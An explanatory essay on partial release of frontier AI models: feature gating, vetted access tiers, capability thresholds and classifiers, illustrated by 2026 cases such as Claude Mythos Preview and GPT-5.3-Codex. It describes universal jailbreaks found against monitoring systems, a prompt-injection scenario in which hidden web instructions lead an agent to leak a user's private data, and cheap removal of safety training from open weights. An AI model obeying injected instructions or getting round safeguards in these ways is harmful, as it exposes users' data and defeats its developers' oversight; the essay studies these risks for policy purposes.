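# Feature gating and access tiers as a middle option between releasing and withholding AI models

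## What partial release means and what forms it takes

In a partial release, a developer launches an AI model but blocks some of its abilities, excludes some users, or both. This is a middle option between selling the model to anyone and keeping it inside the company. Developers mostly use it when a new model is useful to ordinary customers but could also help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both released their strongest models this way.

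On 9 November 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are one model under two names. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable's strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards allow Anthropic to offer it to all users. Organisations that want Mythos have to apply, and Anthropic vets them. The two cost the same and score almost the same on a test of scientific research tasks. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, reports 75.3% for Mythos and 74.6% for Fable, and attributes the difference to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. The page's results table also lists two cybersecurity tests, with figures for Mythos but none for Fable.

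Most customers would struggle to tell the two apart. When Anthropic launched an earlier pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026, it reported that more than 95% of Fable sessions never set off the fallback to a weaker model, and that in those sessions Fable performed essentially as well as Mythos. The differences are in the system around the model, such as the filters, the logs and the rules about who may sign in. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François et al., 2024) had already argued that safety measures are better seen as an attribute of the whole system than of the model inside it. Partial release depends on this distinction between system and model, because it allows a developer to turn one trained model into several products with different risks.

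### Tests, thresholds and exposure

Developers use dangerous capability tests to check whether a model can help cause serious harm. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, cite a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to carry out a simulated multi-step network intrusion from start to finish. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, also mention tests of a model's abilities in biology, chemistry, persuasion and spreading copies of itself.

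Test results are of little use until someone decides how to respond to them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a written policy that sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the policy calls for stronger protection. That protection consists largely of safeguards, meaning any measures that make misuse harder. Examples include training a model to refuse certain requests, monitoring what customers do with it, and using a classifier, a separate AI system that checks requests or answers and can block them. Some developers use a fallback, which sends a blocked request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. The standard attack on safeguards is the jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past them. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour at once.

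The ability to find software flaws is dangerous in the hands of attackers, but it also has honest uses. Landolt and colleagues note that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Leaving the ability out of the model altogether would be simpler than restricting access to it, but would deny it to Mozilla as well as to attackers.

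Partial release therefore leaves a dangerous ability in place but limits exposure, meaning how many people can reach it and how freely. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) uses the European Union's legal definition of risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. Limiting exposure mainly reduces the probability, because a vetted user who turns out to be malicious, or a stranger with a working jailbreak, can still do about as much damage as before.

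General availability, the widest exposure, means release to any customer who accepts the ordinary terms. But the terms of a release don't fully determine how many people can use a model. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, distinguish whether a model is available from whether people can use it in practice. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was free to download, but running it took at least eight specialised processors, about $200,000 of hardware at early 2025 prices. By contrast, people with no technical skill, including malicious ones, can use a closed model if it has a good chat interface.

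### Three levers

A developer can change what the model will do, who may use it, or how the release is labelled.

Feature gating changes what a released model will do by switching off or blocking a particular ability, tool, or kind of input or output. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gives the example of Google's Cloud Vision image service, whose face recognition worked only on a particular set of celebrities.

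Developers can limit who may use a model by creating access tiers, which are classes of users who get a defined set of abilities after a defined check. OpenAI's GPT-3 started with a simple version, in which only users approved by the company could use the model. A trusted access programme is more elaborate and gives vetted users a model with fewer safeguards, as Anthropic does with Mythos. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on giving cyber defenders an advantage, describes options ranging from actively promoting low-risk abilities, through managed access, to denying the riskiest ones by default. In the most extreme form of managed access, only the developer and governments can use the model.

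The "preview" label is the weakest of the levers. Developers use it to describe a release as early, limited or experimental, but the label alone doesn't restrict who can use the model. ChatGPT first appeared in 2022 as a "research preview" that anyone could join. The label does lower expectations, and it makes later changes or a withdrawal easier to explain. It restricts exposure only when combined with a limit on users. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI's chief executive reportedly told employees that GPT-5.6 would begin as a "limited preview", with early access only for a small group of partners, according to Tom's Guide's *The Trump administration just quietly changed how OpenAI will launch* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information.

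Developers combine these levers, sometimes setting different permissions for different groups of users. In June Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for a group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. It also planned a separate programme for biologists, who would get the model with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed but the cybersecurity ones still on. With both programmes, one model would have at least three sets of permissions. A widening is any later step that adds users, restores a blocked ability or loosens a safeguard.

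Developers also restrict access for reasons unrelated to danger. At the same June launch, Anthropic said it would remove Fable 5 from its subscription plans after two weeks and restore it once it had enough computing capacity. Shevlane describes GPT-3's approval system as partly commercially motivated. A limited launch by itself is therefore poor evidence that a dangerous capability test changed the developer's plans, because the developer might have limited the launch even if the result had been reassuring.

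### The gradient and structured access

Two pieces of work supplied most of the ideas behind the practice. The better known is by Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, replaced the choice between "open" and "closed" with six levels:

- fully closed, where nobody outside the developer can use the system
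- gradual or staged release, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019
- hosted access, where people use the model through a website or app
- access through the cloud or an application programming interface (API), a connection that lets other companies' software send requests to the model
- downloadable, where users get the model itself but perhaps not its training data
- fully open, where every component is public

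Releases nearer the open end of the gradient make outside research and audits easier but control harder. Staged release differs from the other levels on the list because it describes a timetable rather than a kind of access. At the hosted, API and downloadable levels, a developer can also choose whether to admit everyone or only selected users. Most partial releases of 2026 fall in the middle of the gradient, where the developer runs the model on its own or a partner's computers and decides who can send it requests.

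Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, had explained a year earlier why that middle region is so useful. A trained model is both a file that people can copy and inspect and a tool that they can use. Structured access lets people use the tool without giving them the file. It needs two sorts of control. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from escaping the use controls by altering the system, for example to remove its refusals, or by building a copy.

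Shevlane also argues that a developer cannot get the same result by publishing some information and holding back the rest. Microsoft researchers tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose answers were often offensive, by publishing the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could get nothing from the model unless they found a substitute for that code online, which gave them full use of it. Withholding the code therefore could not stop the bad uses while allowing the good ones.

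An interface allows settings between full release and withholding. The developer can write rules about permitted uses, watch for breaches, cut off a customer, limit the number of requests or withdraw an ability that turns out to be harmful. The power to revoke matters most for partial release, because nobody can forecast all the uses of a new model before launch. A developer that can withdraw an ability can correct a misjudgment about it later, though it can't undo harm done in the meantime.

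Critics object that this concentrates power in the company that runs the interface. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, and that an open release gives each user freedom to use a model but no say over how others use it. The reply seems right, but it answers the objection only where such an outside body exists. Toh and Jain would have regulators or national AI safety institutes define the tiers and decide who belongs in each. They point out that under the companies' own frameworks, developers still do the sorting.

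### Why downloadable weights leave little room

An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers set by training, anyone can download. Most of the methods above fail for such models. Toh and Jain note that once a copy is on someone else's computer, the developer can no longer monitor its use, impose rate limits, revoke access, investigate abuse or update safeguards. Anyone who downloads the model can also retrain it. In one experiment they cite, researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. Testing the original model for dangerous capabilities is therefore weak evidence of what the altered versions in circulation can do.

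Restricting who can download a model is at best a partial remedy. Solaiman calls such gating unreliable as a technical mechanism because approved users can pass the files on, though it still creates some barrier. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service first and publish the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days. A company can still publish a smaller model and keep the larger one. It can also try technical methods that make a downloaded model hard to retrain, though Shevlane considers this an uphill struggle. With any of these measures, the company cannot take back a model that people have already downloaded.

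Open-weight models also limit what the makers of closed models can achieve by restricting access. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that this model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. When the two are that close, vetting the closed model's customers does little to reduce exposure.

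### Two readings of the practice

On a favourable reading, partial release lets dangerous capability tests influence a company's decisions when they otherwise would not. If the company can only launch or withhold a model, a worrying result has to outweigh the model's whole commercial value, which it probably rarely would. Blocking some cybersecurity requests costs far less, so the company can respond to a moderately bad result with a moderate restriction and still sell the model.

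Landolt and colleagues argue for something close to this, using a game-theoretic model of software security. The AI company moves first by choosing who gets the new model and when. Attackers then race to exploit software flaws while defenders race to patch them. Attackers have less to do, since defenders must also test the patch and wait for people to install it. Giving the model to both sides at once, or to neither, preserves the attackers' advantage, while giving it to defenders first puts defenders ahead. They conclude that the order of access is the important decision, and that existing safety policies omit it because they settle only whether to deploy. That last claim is somewhat strong, since the policies they describe can also call for additional safeguards. The result also depends on attackers staying a model generation behind during the early-access period.

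On the sceptical reading, partial release postpones the risky decision to a moment when fewer people are looking. The launch of a new model brings press coverage, outside testing and a system card, in which the developer reports the model's tests and safeguards. A later expansion of access may bring only a short notice. Anthropic's product page for Mythos lists several expansions, including the extension of Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders, to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries. Each step is small compared with what the company has already allowed, so none looks like a decision to release a dangerous model, although together they may amount to one.

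The move from Mythos Preview to Fable 5 can support either reading. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a limited group of defenders and makers of critical software. By 9 June the public could use a model of that class, Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic had built new classifiers in between, and it published a system card and brought in outside testers, so it acted fairly openly. But it had also said in April that it hoped to release such abilities to all its users eventually, and in June it gave priority to releasing Fable as soon as it safely could, even with overly broad safeguards that it meant to narrow afterwards. That narrowing is harder to reconcile with the favourable reading, because each adjustment restores some of the blocked ability after the scrutiny at launch has passed.

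## How a capability test leads to a restriction

A developer that gets a worrying test result has to compare it with a threshold, choose safeguards, decide who may use the model and get someone to approve the plan before a restricted launch. The companies' policies describe these steps in some detail, but each step leaves much to judgement. The best-known restriction of 2026, on Claude Mythos Preview, did not come from a policy threshold.

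### From test result to sign-off

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out every step from capability test to restriction. It covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High threshold, at which a model significantly increases an existing danger, and a Critical threshold, at which it creates an unprecedented one. The framework addresses only severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

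OpenAI starts with automated tests and sets their pass marks in advance. The testers use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, because refusals would hide what it can do, and give it the best supporting software they have. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because techniques to draw out a model's abilities keep improving after launch. If the automated results are not enough, it can add slower studies, such as laboratory trials or attempts by experts to misuse the model.

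The test results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which also considers the quality of the tests and other evidence. A passing score alone does not settle whether the model has crossed the threshold, because no test measures the threshold directly. In cybersecurity, for example, a model reaches High if it can automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", and somebody has to decide whether a simulated network was hardened enough to count.

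How a company interprets a threshold can matter as much as how it measures the model. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for models that could significantly help a capable team to develop new biological or chemical weapons. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the company concedes that on a very literal reading this model and many others already give such teams "significant help", because they make people more productive in general. Anthropic decided that the threshold meant much greater help, like continuous access to a world-leading expert, and said it would probably reword the policy. OpenAI had done something similar in February, when it first treated a model as High in cybersecurity. It said that its policy was ambiguous about models used inside the company, and that extra safeguards for internal use were needed only if such a model could also work autonomously for long periods.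 Both companies may be right about what they originally meant, but a threshold constrains a company less if the company settles its meaning after seeing the results.

OpenAI's staff then list the ways the model could lead to severe harm and match each with safeguards to prevent it. For malicious users, they can argue that the model won't give dangerous help, that monitoring will catch misuse before it does too much damage, or that the people with access won't misuse the model. Any one of these arguments can be enough if it is strong. Choosing who gets access is therefore one of the safeguards, and a company whose filters are not ready can compensate by limiting access to a few customers.

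OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk but sets no numerical threshold. It may also relax its requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, provided that it says so publicly, does not meaningfully add to the overall risk and stays more protective than the competitor. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) likewise takes into account what other public models can do and how well their makers protect them. The same test score could therefore lead to a strict restriction at first and a much lighter one months later.

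OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision, accepts any remaining risk and can act without the group, but the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms. At Anthropic, an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer determines how a new model changes the company's assessment of risk. Google DeepMind's policy leaves approval to "the appropriate governance function", and Google (2026) describes a Launch Review forum that approves model releases. A newsletter review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the policy for saying little about governance and for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability. Most of that criticism would also apply to OpenAI and Anthropic.

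### What the policies say about limited release

OpenAI is the most explicit about using limited access as a safeguard. Its examples include "iterated deployment to wider user groups", identity checks, and different conditions for different users, such as caps on the number of requests. If the Safety Advisory Group finds the planned safeguards inadequate, it can recommend other deployment conditions. Under the policy, its recommendations should be as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. This favours partial release, since blocking one ability usually disrupts a launch less than delaying the launch does.

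OpenAI reviews every frontier model it plans to deploy externally, with no exemption for previews. A significant change in deployment conditions can also call for a new review. OpenAI's examples include adding features, letting customers retrain the model, and publishing the weights, but they don't include admitting more users.

Under the policy that Google DeepMind (2025) announced that February, a model that had reached a critical threshold could go on general release only after a governance body had approved a safety case, a structured argument that the risk was acceptable. The announcement did not require this approval for a preview for selected customers. The April 2026 version closes most of this gap by requiring approval before any external deployment.

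A footnote in Google DeepMind's policy allows the company to skip its capability assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a small number of trusted testers, if the reviewers would accept the risk even assuming the model had reached a threshold. This is reasonable up to a point, because the reviewers have to assume the worst about a model they haven't fully assessed, but it means that a limited release can come before the dangerous capability tests. The policy also lists user verification among its possible safeguards and notes that small, private deployments may pose substantially less risk than public ones, but it doesn't define "small".

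Anthropic's policy gives less direction about who should get a model. Earlier versions required the company to decide whether each model needed a particular package of protections. Version 3, adopted in February 2026, puts more weight on an overall assessment of risk, and Anthropic must publish an updated assessment whenever it releases a significantly more capable model. It is unclear whether a limited release triggers this requirement. Anthropic published the assessment for Mythos Preview anyway, although it writes in the system card both that it decided to release the model to a small number of partners and that "the model has not been released".

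*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve developers, including Meta and xAI. Meta's 2025 framework has little room for partial release. If a model reaches the framework's High risk level, Meta is to keep it within a small research team until mitigations bring the risk down to moderate. This suits Meta, which was then publishing the weights of its main models and so could not rely on controlling access later. xAI's 2025 framework, by contrast, names tiered availability as a safeguard. xAI may reserve a model's full functionality for trusted parties, partners and government agencies, and may set different controls for phone app users and businesses using the API.

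### The Mythos Preview decision

Anthropic first let its staff use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's own systems. Over the following weeks, the company tested the model's cybersecurity skills and found that the standard tests were too easy. Cybench is a public set of challenges in which the solver breaks into deliberately flawed software to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic ran 35 of the 40 challenges ten times each, and Mythos Preview solved them every time. On CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks that involve reproducing known flaws in real software, it scored 83%, against 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model.

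A test cannot measure how far a model's ability exceeds what a perfect score requires. The company's security researchers therefore had the model look for zero-days, flaws that nobody had yet reported and that it could not have memorised from its training data. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple procedure. The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment, asked the model to find a security vulnerability, and left it to read the code and experiment. They ran many copies at once, each starting from a different file, and had another copy check the reports.

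With this method, Mythos Preview found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest flaw was 27 years old and let an attacker on the internet crash a machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The thousand runs that found it also produced several dozen other findings and cost less than $20,000 in total. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for a way to take over a machine remotely, went home, and had a working exploit the next morning.

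The ability to exploit flaws had improved most. Opus 4.6 had found vulnerabilities in the part of Firefox 147 that runs web pages' code, but it turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. The test was easier than a real attack. In the version that the system card describes, Anthropic left out the browser's sandbox, which normally contains the damage from such a flaw, and almost every successful run relied on the same two bugs. The difference between the two models is still large. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) later wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview's ability to develop exploits was one of Anthropic's primary reasons for not choosing a general release.

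Outsiders could not check most of these findings at the time, because software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws and Anthropic was keeping the rest secret. Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its reports so that it could later prove it had them. Some independent evidence did support the findings. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) traced the OpenBSD fix to a patch of 25 March, in code that was indeed about 27 years old. The UK government's tests also supported the findings, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Epoch AI, a research group, gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks to see whether the claims were overhyped, and concluded that the model was a major advance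 in exploit development. According to the system card, however, the outside results showed only that the model could attack small company networks with weak security, not well-defended targets.

On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available. It gave access to a small group of partners that maintain important software, and its terms allowed them to use the model only for cybersecurity. This reversed the usual pattern of feature gating, since the partners could use the model's dangerous ability but not its harmless ones. Anthropic used classifiers to detect three categories of cyber misuse but did not block any requests, because blocking would have hindered the partners' defensive work. For future models on general release, it planned to block clearly malicious requests, such as those for computer worms, and most requests for exploits.

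According to a footnote in the system card, the decision did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy's requirements. Under that policy, the card covers two kinds of chemical and biological threat, sabotage by a misaligned model, and automated research, but not cyberattacks. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risk from the covered threats remained low. The policy did lead Anthropic to apply classifiers that blocked dangerous requests about biological weapons, even from its vetted partners, and to restrict who could get an exemption.

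The test findings therefore contributed to the decision to restrict the model, but the formal threshold did not require it. This approach has some merit, because nobody can list every danger in advance, and a company that restricted only what its policy told it to restrict might have sold this model to everyone. Anthropic seems to have wanted to keep the freedom to go beyond its policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.1 five days before the announcement, and Anthropic said the update made clearer that the company could take measures the policy did not require, such as pausing development.

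The drawback is that Anthropic can also lift a voluntary restriction at any time. If a threshold had required the limit on users, the company's policy would have obliged it to show that the risk had fallen, or that new safeguards were good enough, before widening access. Because the limit was voluntary, outsiders could hold Anthropic only to its stated intentions.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the High classification

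OpenAI had reached a restriction by the formal route two months earlier, with GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software that it launched on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) rates the model High for both biology and chemistry and cybersecurity. The biology and chemistry rating was not new, and OpenAI carried over the safeguards from other GPT-5 models. But this was the first time OpenAI had rated a model High for cybersecurity, and that rating led to restricted access.

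OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and concluded that all of them required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently. It used one test for each skill. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests. OpenAI considered this necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, because the test networks had no active defenders and were tidier than real ones. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model deserved the rating, but applied it as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that the model had that level of ability.

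The new model completed 12 of 15 scenarios on a set of simulated networks, a substantial gain over the 8 completed by its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. The two performed equally well on capture-the-flag challenges. GPT-5.2-Codex had missed the High rating for lack of consistency, which OpenAI measured with CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications. The new model scored 90% on that test and the old one 87%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three runs out of 102. If CVE-Bench was the test that had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below the threshold, a very small change in performance helped to trigger a new set of safeguards.

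Results from an outside tester, the security company Irregular, were less impressive. The model did slightly worse than its predecessor at researching and exploiting vulnerabilities, scoring 72% against 75%, and solved none of the challenges in a harder test of multi-stage attacks. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes the High rating as "a conservative deployment posture". That seems fair, and one would want a threshold to be conservative. But it was also fairly easy for OpenAI to be conservative, because the restriction that followed was mild.

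Anyone who logged in could use the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities by default. People who frequently made high-risk requests had to verify their identity through the Trusted Access for Cyber programme or lose access to those abilities. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse clearly harmful requests, monitored conversations and sent some risky ones to a weaker model.

The Safety Advisory Group found these safeguards sufficient, although the evidence was mixed. Attackers hired by OpenAI had spent 1,375 hours on the monitoring system and found six complete universal jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute developed one in about ten hours. OpenAI decided not to delay the launch because of them, arguing that someone who got past the filters would still face account monitoring and a possible ban. Another committee could have asked for a smaller group of users based on the same results.

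In March, OpenAI extended its existing safeguards for High cyber ability to a general-purpose model for the first time, with GPT-5.4 Thinking.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber ability, a much more demanding threshold, in Astra, a model it had not yet released. At that level, the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI only partly halted development. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), also from OpenAI, describes a two-week pause in one type of training, an indefinite hold on the largest planned training run, and much stricter monitoring and security, under which some work on Astra continued. The company attributed the slowdown partly to Astra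 and partly to a recent security incident involving Hugging Face.

This is the clearest case of a developer giving something up because of a formal threshold. But eleven days after the announcement about Astra, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework now that its models were approaching or reaching the thresholds in it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The old framework probably did need work, since OpenAI had never specified what safeguards a Critical model would require.

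### Checking whether a test carried weight

A company can restrict a model for one reason and cite a test result as another. Four conditions help to tell whether the test really influenced the decision:

- the company had the result before it decided on the restriction
- it cites the result as a reason
- the restriction fits the risk that the test measured
- without the result, the launch would have been different

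The last condition matters most. It is also the hardest to establish, because it concerns a launch that never happened. The best substitute is usually the previous model's launch.

Mythos Preview does well on this check. Anthropic says the cybersecurity findings came first and that it chose a limited release because of them. Only Anthropic can confirm that order, though the OpenBSD patch shows that it had at least some of the findings by late March. The restriction fits the risk in that the partners were defenders and could use the model only for defence. But it was far broader than the risk, since it also kept the model from people who wanted help with chemistry homework or a spreadsheet. This was probably because Anthropic did not yet have filters it trusted to separate the dangerous uses from the rest. Willison quotes the company as saying that it needed to make progress on such safeguards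 before its users could safely have models of this class.

Without the cybersecurity concerns, Anthropic would probably have sold Mythos Preview to everyone. It had never published a system card for a model without making the model commercially available, and it had put Opus 4.6, which almost never managed to write an exploit, on general sale. The comparison with Opus 4.6 is imperfect because Mythos Preview was more capable in nearly every way, not just in cybersecurity. But Anthropic considered the other risks it assessed to be low, and it gave cybersecurity as the main reason for holding the model back.

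The GPT-5.3-Codex system card bases the safeguards directly on the model's cybersecurity rating. The restriction also matches the tested capability more closely than Mythos Preview's did, because it applied only to risky cybersecurity work. The timing is less clear. OpenAI says the safeguards took months of work, and its hired attackers were already testing the monitoring system on earlier models in December 2025, so it was preparing the restriction before it had this model's results. Its policy calls for such preparation when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, so the early start doesn't count against the test as the reason for the restriction. The result determined when OpenAI switched the safeguards on but had little effect on their design.

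Rating the new model High in cybersecurity had only a small effect on its launch. OpenAI had judged GPT-5.2-Codex very capable in this area but below High. If it had judged the new model the same way, heavy users of the cybersecurity abilities might not have had to verify their identity, and fewer requests would have gone to a weaker model, but most customers would not have noticed a difference.

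In these two cases, the restriction imposed at the company's discretion was severe, while the one triggered by a formal threshold was light. Two cases are too few to establish a general rule, and the models differed greatly in ability. Still, someone checking only whether the companies followed their written policies would have missed the more consequential decision.

### Other explanations for limited access

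There is no direct evidence that Anthropic limited Mythos Preview in April because it lacked the computing power to serve everyone. The explanation is plausible, since Anthropic cited capacity two months later when it planned to take Fable 5 out of its subscriptions, but some details fit poorly. On its *Project Glasswing* page, Anthropic offers up to $100 million in free usage, enough for 800 billion output tokens (fragments of words) at the listed price of $125 per million. A company short of capacity would be more likely to ration the model by price or volume, and would have no reason to care whether a partner used its share for security work. A shortage could still have made the decision easier without being the reason for it.

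The price could also have limited the number of customers, but a high price does not require vetting. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, and a model that expensive might never have had a mass market. Anthropic could still have sold it at the same price to anyone willing to pay, and would presumably have earned more.

Publicity is harder to rule out as a motive. Willison remarks that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, and the announcement did draw attention to how capable Anthropic's model was. He still thought the caution was justified. Maintainers of the Linux kernel and of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had been saying for weeks that AI-generated security reports had gone from mostly worthless to often very good. Together with the tests by the AI Security Institute and Epoch AI, this shows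 that the danger was real but not what Anthropic's motives were, and a company can welcome publicity from a decision it would have made anyway. The publicity explanation is weaker because the main findings held up and Anthropic gave up sales to the general public for about two months.

None of these explanations fits GPT-5.3-Codex well. OpenAI could hardly have been saving computing power when every logged-in user had access, and an identity check for heavy users would attract little publicity. A commercial motive is more likely. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledges that restrictions on cybersecurity requests have caused trouble for people doing legitimate work, and presents the programme as a way to reduce it. OpenAI also expected other developers, including makers of open-weight models, to offer similar abilities soon. It therefore had good reason to keep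 security professionals as customers, which may explain why it chose such a light restriction, but the High rating remains the best explanation for why it added one at all.

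## Blocking parts of a model that everyone can use

A developer that wants to restrict a model but still sell it to everyone has to block the dangerous part and keep the rest working. It can leave a feature out of the product, block certain requests with classifiers, or keep dangerous material out of the model's training data. Anthropic relied mainly on classifiers when it put Claude Fable 5 on general sale in June 2026. Leaving out features and filtering training data are simpler, but neither does much to restrict a skill like hacking.

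### Leaving a feature out

In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web, run code in a terminal and read a user's files in services such as Google Drive. For this version, OpenAI disabled ChatGPT's memory feature, which carries details about a user from one conversation to the next. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company did this to limit the damage from prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document in the hope that the agent will obey them. An agent that has private facts about its user and can visit websites might send those facts to the attacker, and disabling memory left it with fewer to send. For the same reason, OpenAI limited the terminal's internet access to little more than downloading images and certain datasets, such as official government ones.

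OpenAI had evidence that training alone would not solve the problem. In one test, hidden instructions told the agent to look up sensitive information and pass it on. The agent resisted 67% of the time, compared with 75% for one version of Operator, an earlier browsing product. The test covered the model without the product's filters and confirmation requests, so real attacks would probably have succeeded less often.

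If a developer leaves a feature out, nobody can jailbreak it, and the developer doesn't have to tell honest users from attackers. But this works only when the danger lies in a part that the developer can detach. Memory can be detached because it is a set of notes stored outside the model. The skill of finding software flaws is inside the model and mixed up with the skill of fixing them, so the developer can't just switch it off.

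A feature may be missing for reasons unrelated to dangerous capabilities. OpenAI disabled memory in ChatGPT agent at launch to protect users' data. As a precaution, it also treated the agent as High in biology and chemistry under its Preparedness Framework and added safeguards for that, so someone following the launch might have mistakenly connected the rating with the missing memory.

### Keeping material out of training

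A developer can try to keep a model from learning a skill by not training it on that skill. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the company avoided training Opus 5, which it launched in July 2026, on cybersecurity tasks, as it had with Opus 4.8. Opus 5 still became much better at these tasks because it was more capable in general.

In one of Anthropic's internal tests, a model gets a starting point in an open-source program and has to find a flaw and then exploit it. Quartz (2026) reported that Opus 5 found a flaw in 79.4% of the targets, up from 61.5% for Opus 4.8 and almost level with the 80% for Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 without cybersecurity safeguards. Opus 5 produced 4 full exploits, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and none for Opus 4.8. Leaving out the cybersecurity tasks may explain the remaining gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5, but the two models differ in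 too many other ways to be sure.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published a cleaner comparison in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rose steadily during the later stages of training. Moonshot traced the rise to security-related content in the general training data and to security tasks among the practice problems. It removed both, kept the ordinary coding tasks, and compared the resulting model with one trained with that material left in. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model chose.

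The version with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Removing the security material therefore undid only about a sixth of the 57-point rise from Kimi K3.

Maier calls the cut more modest than Moonshot's framing suggests, which seems right, because an attacker whose tool works 80% of the time is not much worse off than one whose tool works 90% of the time. But Moonshot's aim was also modest. It did not want Kimi to extend what freely available models could do. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model, scored 85.7%, so the cut moved Kimi from just above that model to just below it.

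The effect was probably small because hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming skill. A model that can follow how a large program uses memory, and can debug it, has already learned much of what it needs to attack that program. The advantage of removing training material over using classifiers is that the restriction is part of the weights, so it still has some effect after people download them. For a model that the developer hosts, removing material works better alongside classifiers than in place of them. Anthropic also put classifiers on Opus 5. They let the model look for flaws in source code but block it from writing exploits, carrying out practice attacks on computer systems, and searching compiled programs for flaws.

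### How Fable 5's classifiers work

Anthropic could not leave hacking or biology out of Fable 5's training, because Mythos 5's vetted users needed those skills from the same model, so it had to block the skills in Fable 5 from outside the model.

Anthropic chose to add the blocks largely because Mythos 5 scored so high in tests. When asked to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced a full working exploit in 88.4% of attempts, against 8.8% for Opus 4.8. As with Mythos Preview, no formal threshold required the decision. Anthropic had placed Mythos 5 in the lower of two cybersecurity tiers in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

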